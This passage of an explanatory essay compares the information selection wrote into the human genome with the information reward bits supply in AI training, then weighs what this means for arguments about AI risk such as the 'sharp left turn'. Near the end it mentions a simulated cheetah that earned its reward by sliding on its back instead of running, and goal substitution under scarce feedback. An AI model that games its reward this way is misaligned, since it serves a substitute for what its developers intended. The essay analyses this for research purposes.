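The other method, temporal difference learning, is a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a program's estimate of each position toward its estimate of the position that followed. In the board game Othello, with about 7 possible moves at each of 60 turns, Lucas puts the limit at about 166 bits per game. Nearly all of this is information about which positions follow which, and the program uses little of it early in training. If the program learns only from the final result, which can be a win, a loss or a draw, the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per game, which is still between 3 and 280 times the evolutionary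 limit.

Lucas tested the limits with a simple game in which players take turns occupying squares without knowing which ones are valuable. Temporal difference learning found the best strategy in far fewer games than evolution did. The limits correctly predicted which method would finish first, but not how many games each would need, and both methods gained information much more slowly than their limits allowed. If limits are only good enough to rank methods whose limits are far apart, we can learn almost nothing about whether human evolution or a large training run gained more from the small gap between their central estimates.

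*Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (2022) compares natural selection with an ideal statistician instead of a neural network. It treats a standard model of selection and drift as an algorithm that learns which genotype is fitter from information the environment sends to the population, as if through a communication channel. It then measures how efficiently the algorithm uses that information compared with a method based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new evidence. It gives no total for the human lineage.

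### What could reverse the order

The table shows how much each uncertain factor could change its side of the comparison.

| Factor | Values compared | Ratio between the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution: theory of the limit | 0.1 to 1 bit per generation, or 600 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Evolution: fitness variance, V | 0.003 or 0.497 | 170 |
| Evolution: effective population size, Ne | 10,000 or 85,000 | 8.5 |
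| Evolution: number of generations | 190,000 or 400,000 | 2 |
| Training: number of episodes in a large run | 10 million or 5 billion | 500 |
| Training: pass rate | 1% or 50% | 12 |
| Training: overlap among 16 attempts at a task | complete or none | 16 |

Evolution's total stays larger than R1-Zero's under most of these changes. Even with the lowest fitness variance in any of the wild animal populations, evolution's upper limit would be about twice R1-Zero's. A realistic pass rate and overlap among attempts would widen the gap. In the extreme case where each group of 16 attempts carried a single bit, R1-Zero's rewards would have supplied about 330,000 bits.

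The choice of theory does reverse that order. The older limits give the human lineage at most 250,000 bits, a twentieth of R1-Zero's ceiling. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* mentions 3 bits per generation for parents with sixteen children, but even that rate would give only 750,000 bits.

The higher figure is the right one to use as a ceiling, because the older limits assume that selection is strong and its outcome certain. The older limits are still a better guide to what probably happened, since the lineage seems to have retained between 0.3 and 0.9 bits per generation.

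Evolution's position is much less secure against a large run in 2026. The central estimate for training is less than three times the one for evolution, so almost any factor in the table could reverse the order. An effective population of 85,000 would put evolution ahead by a factor of three. Evolution would also lead, by a slightly smaller margin, if it kept its central value of 1.5 × 10⁸ and the run consisted entirely of million-token episodes that each delivered a full bit. Counting graded rewards and text from the environment, which the one-bit limit leaves out, would favour training.

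Companies could remove the largest uncertainty on the training side by publishing the number of episodes, the average pass rate and the number of different tasks. Otherwise the total will remain a guess, and it may not grow steadily. Oxford AIGI cites research by the evaluation organisation METR in which the length of the tasks that models could complete doubled every seven months. If episodes lengthened that fast, a fixed amount of computing would be enough for only about 30% as many of them a year later.

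### All of life and all of training

Including pretraining makes the ranking much clearer. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the text used to train leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 3 bits per token, ten trillion tokens supply 3 × 10¹³ bits, which is 200,000 times the central ceiling for the human lineage and 10,000 times the high ceiling.

The gap remains even if the evolutionary total is extended back to the origin of life. Worden's figure of 100 million generations for the evolution of animal brains, at 600 bits per generation, would give a ceiling of 6 × 10¹⁰ bits. The genome can hold only a tenth of that, so over such long periods it is more useful to count the information the genome still contains. The working estimate for the functional genome is 2.5 × 10⁸ bits. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters and could store about 1.3 × 10¹²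 bits at 2 bits per parameter, or about 5,000 times as much. This overstates the difference because it compares what the model could store with what the genome retains, but the two would be equal only if the model left more than 99.9% of its capacity unused.

The genome's total may also be too high. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) get about 4 × 10⁸ bits (49 megabytes) by assigning 2 bits to every site that selection protects, but they argue that this kind of count is unreliable. In a model they consider, where each site's effect depends on all the others, a random genome of 5 million sites would acquire only about 17 helpful mutations before any further single change would be harmful. Selection would then protect every site, and the count would give 10 million bits, although nearly all of the sequence would still be random. Real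 genes interact much less than that, so the count is probably much less inflated for humans.

If the evolutionary total covers all of life but the training total covers only rewards, evolution's total is clearly larger than R1-Zero's. The functional genome contains about 47 times the most information that R1-Zero's rewards could have supplied. The genome's total is below the central estimate of the ceiling for a large run, so that comparison is inconclusive.

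Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, make a much broader comparison, in which the total for life is far larger than the total for AI. They count one operation each time a chemical bond forms or breaks in a living thing. Photosynthesis captures about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight, enough for 10³³ to 10³⁵ operations per second. Over the four billion years of life on Earth, that adds up to between 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵² operations. They compare this total with the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits of data used to train language models.

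Those two quantities have different units. The counterpart of a chemical operation is an arithmetic operation, and a large training run performs around 10²⁶ of those. Life would still have performed at least 10²⁴ times as many operations, but almost none of them added information to a genome. A cell that digests sugar for an hour performs a vast number of chemical operations without changing the DNA it passes on.

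## Whether a genetic bit and a training bit do the same work

Human evolution since the split from chimpanzees and a large reinforcement-learning run could each supply at most about 10⁸ bits, but equal numbers of bits needn't have equal effects. A change to the human genome alters how a body grows, including a brain that then spends decades learning, whereas a reward alters a model that has already learned most of what it knows.

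### A genome much smaller than the brain it builds

A very simple animal's genome could list every connection between its nerve cells. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which ones connect has 302 × 302 entries of one bit each, or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome has about 10⁸ base pairs, which at two bits each could hold that table about 2,000 times.

The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, by Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), estimates that listing the connections between them would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 170,000 times the genome's full capacity, and 4 million times the 2.5 × 10⁸ bits that the functional genome seems to hold. They call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

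The genome must therefore hold rules for growing connections instead of a list of them. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is just as short for a billion neurons as for a hundred. But simple rules tend to produce regular patterns, and many animals are born with very specific abilities. Young spiders can build webs, and rats that have never met a fox fear the smell of one.

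Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules could produce a network with a specific skill. They used a large neural network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its "genome". The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates the whole large network. They trained the large network for several steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, generated a new large network from it, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well a newly generated network performed before any training of its own.

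| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

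Random guessing would score 10% on the digits and photographs. At 322-fold compression, about 2,000 numbers generated a digit network with 600,000 weights.

Even 3,500-fold compression is far short of what the cortex would need. But the smallest possible "genome" in this method grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could in principle allow much greater compression. No one knows whether a network as capable as the cortex would still work after that much compression.

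Compression sometimes improved what the networks learned. Ordinary networks often moved the simulated cheetah by tumbling or sliding on its back, which scored about as well as running. The generated networks made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. But a network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. On the photographs, the generated networks began with a higher score but didn't learn any faster from there.

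These experiments show what a small genome could hold, but not how selection could put it there. In each cycle, the researchers copied what the large network had learned back into the small one. Animals can't do this, because what they learn in life doesn't change the DNA they pass on.

Other researchers have simulated evolution without that shortcut. Their networks passed on their initial weights, with random changes, and learning affected only which networks reproduced. After 4,000 generations, new networks were no better at the task before training, but they mastered it in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597. Selection had favored initial weights that helped the networks learn but didn't contain the answers. However, the simulated genome held every weight, so there was no bottleneck.

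### What evolution could have stored

The genome is also too small to store a leading model's weights. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel concludes that evolution instead found good hyperparameters and loss functions, and that people do the equivalent of training their weights during their lives. Hyperparameters are the settings of a learning process, such as the size of the network. A loss function measures how badly the network is doing, so it determines what it learns. Built-in drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity play a similar role in animals.

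The genome's size doesn't rule out inherited knowledge, though, because a short description can generate a large network that already works, as in the digit experiment. The genome could therefore hold some skills as well as the settings for learning others. Human babies can do very little at birth, which suggests learning matters more in humans than in spiders.

If selection mostly changed the settings, a few bits could have had large effects. A mutation that added one more round of division to the cells that produce neurons would double the number of neurons, though changing one nucleotide stores at most 2 bits. A reward in an ordinary training run can't make a similar change, because developers fix the model's size and learning rule before reinforcement learning begins.

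People seem to learn from less data than models do. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but self-driving cars have needed far more training.

Part of the explanation is that the teenager already knows a lot about roads, objects and other people. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed the value of such knowledge by disguising the ladders, enemies and other objects in a simple video game. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The experiment shows that adults rely heavily on prior knowledge, but not how much of it they inherited. They must have learned some of it, such as the fact that keys open doors.

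Prior experience also can't be the whole explanation, because no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after spending the equivalent of 18 years exploring simulated worlds, watching videos and reading. Self-driving cars would have been much easier to develop if one existed.

The brain's size may help, because larger models need less data to reach the same performance. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. But under a standard formula for how performance depends on size and data, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data. People probably don't make up the difference through their senses either. Sights and sounds might raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence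 as anyone else.

The brain's inherited way of learning therefore probably explains part of the gap. Nearly all the DNA behind it is older than the human lineage, so the roughly 100,000 bits added since the split from chimpanzees can't account for all of human learning ability.

### Why a few reward bits can do so much

Reinforcement learning can improve a model very quickly even though each episode delivers little information, plausibly because all of that information is about the task. Most of the bits in pretraining concern which word comes next, and that rarely determines whether a proof is correct. The experiments with 13 trainable numbers support this explanation, since rewards raised accuracy more than copying worked solutions did.

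Another argument for the same explanation is weaker. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well than a policy gradient, even though it gives the model a target at every token, which might suggest that the extra bits are noise. But when the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline, the two methods make the same updates, because failed attempts contribute nothing to the policy gradient. The targets at every token therefore add no information. When policy gradients do better, the reason must be something else, such as making failed attempts less likely or using more recent attempts.

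Selection also acts on the whole body, because reproduction depends on all of it, and much of human adaptation has been a response to viruses. In a training run on mathematics and programming, every reward is for work in those subjects. A comparison of how much each process contributed to reasoning ability therefore has to reduce the evolutionary total by a large but unknown amount.

### What both totals leave out

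The count of DNA changes leaves out everything a child learns from other people. At the 3 bits per token used for pretraining, a childhood's 200 million tokens of language supply 6 × 10⁸ bits, four times the central ceiling for six million years of selection. Young children are presumably worse than trained models at predicting text, so they could receive more than 3 bits per token, though they forget much of what they hear.

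Pope tries to compare the speeds of cultural and genetic evolution. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture permanently, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome.

This calculation counts updates, so it assumes that one brain update adds at least as much information as a generation of selection. At 1 bit per update, the part that lasts would be about 120,000 bits per person per generation, only 200 times the 600-bit ceiling for selection. But since the cultural figure includes only what lasts, the fairer comparison is with the 0.3 to 0.9 bits per generation that the human genome seems to have retained. That ratio is between 130,000 and 400,000, which agrees with or exceeds Pope's estimate. The agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because both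 the bit per update and the one part in 10,000 are guesses.

Other animals also pass on more than genes. Some teach their young, many imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. Critics of Pope take this as evidence that evolution hadn't overlooked an easy way to pass on learning. A reasonable reply is that these ways of passing things on give each generation roughly the same head start, whereas human culture accumulates.

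Pretraining is the largest source of a model's information that this comparison omits. Ten trillion tokens at 3 bits each supply about 50,000 times as much information as the language one person encounters in childhood. Both have much the same origin, because pretraining text is mostly a record of human culture.

Developers also add a great deal of human work after pretraining. Patel reports that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking criteria. The tasks can be as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files. If a company trained its model to imitate a million of these solutions, each 1,000 tokens long, they would supply 3 × 10⁹ bits, more than seven times the central estimate of the ceiling for a large run's rewards. Some of what people attribute to reinforcement learning may therefore come from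 the examples that preceded it.

### Which arguments about AI risk depend on the count

Pope was arguing against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Some people who expect this point to human history, where technology took off after a long period of slow biological change. Pope argues that progress accelerated once culture preserved some of what each generation's brains had learned in billions of updates. AI training has no comparable loss of learning between generations to eliminate, so on this view there is no reason to expect a similar jump.

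Pope argues that the same mechanism could operate in AI only if developers created a learning process inside the model, gave it about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer training process, and left it unsupervised. Experiments with nested learning have used far smaller ratios. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing in the inner process than in the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process.

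This argument needs a rough ratio between two kinds of learning. It doesn't depend on whether selection's upper limit is 10⁷ or 10⁹ bits, or on whether that limit is higher than a training run's.

Reasoning models make the ratio less favorable to Pope's argument. A commenter on his post asks whether long chains of reasoning bring AI training closer to evolution, since a model now does so much thinking before each reward. An episode of a million tokens delivers at most one bit. By Pope's count, a 20-year human life contains 1.2 billion updates and adds at most 0.06 bits to the genome, or about 20 billion updates per bit. A token and a brain update aren't the same thing, but training on long tasks has clearly become more like evolution in this respect. The reply in the comments is that training can act on the contents of the reasoning, while selection can't act on what an animal saw or thought.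 The model also keeps its weights from one episode to the next, whereas a baby doesn't inherit what its parents learned.

Defenders of the analogy object that a single historical case is still evidence, even if we understand why it happened. The strength of evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If the takeoff of human technology was almost certain once culture began to accumulate, whether or not learning systems have a general tendency to make sudden jumps, that ratio is about 1 and the takeoff provides about log₂ 1 = 0 bits of evidence for the tendency. If the takeoff was almost certain with the tendency but had only a one-in-four chance without it, the ratio is about 4 and the takeoff provides about 2 bits.

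Pope's position depends on the first answer, and the origins of culture are probably too poorly understood to justify such confidence. Perhaps our ancestors could already pass on plenty of information but hadn't yet discovered a few crucial ideas. A 128-bit message might have been enough to start the process. The size of the channel would then explain very little, and a sudden jump in AI would be easier to imagine.

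Steven Byrnes rejects the analogy for a different reason. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) compares the genome to the code that engineers write, evolution to the engineers, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training of a model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.)

Byrnes mainly argues that people have designed every important learning algorithm themselves. Automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms poorly, because they take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles.

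Counting bits cannot refute this argument, but if it is right, comparing the two totals is a mistake. Selection would correspond to decades of decisions by researchers, and a training run to the pleasures and pains of one person's life. But language models fit this scheme imperfectly. A trained model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, using a procedure that no engineer wrote. Byrnes acknowledges a limited version of this ability in GPT-3, a 2020 language model, but doubts that it is the kind of learning artificial general intelligence would need.

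*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 post, accepts the analogy and draws an optimistic conclusion. It argues that human intelligence was a success by evolution's standard because it led to an enormous increase in the number of people. If intelligence usually worked against reproduction, the post adds, we should find traces of earlier species that became intelligent and then died out. This argument doesn't depend on counting bits either. However, only one species is known to have developed advanced technology, and its growing numbers don't show that its members want what evolution selected for.

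The totals matter most for an argument about feedback. Another comment on Pope's post suggests that AI systems receive far more feedback from training than the human system of drives received from evolution. If so, people's indifference to reproductive fitness might only show what happens when feedback is scarce. The commenter is unsure whether the difference matters.

The size of the difference between training and evolution depends on where a model's goals come from. Pope believes that models get their values mostly from training data, and pretraining supplies at least 200,000 times as much information as the central estimate of the most that evolution could have written into the genome. If goals come mainly from reinforcement learning, the difference could be small, or evolution could even have supplied more information.

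More feedback also helps only if it distinguishes the intended goal from its substitutes. Before contraception, a desire for sex usually led to children, so selection only weakly favored a separate desire for descendants. A larger population or another million generations would have added bits, but not necessarily bits that distinguished wanting sex from wanting descendants. Similarly, the researchers wanted the simulated cheetah to run, but sliding on its back earned about the same reward, so thousands more episodes would have done little to stop the sliding.
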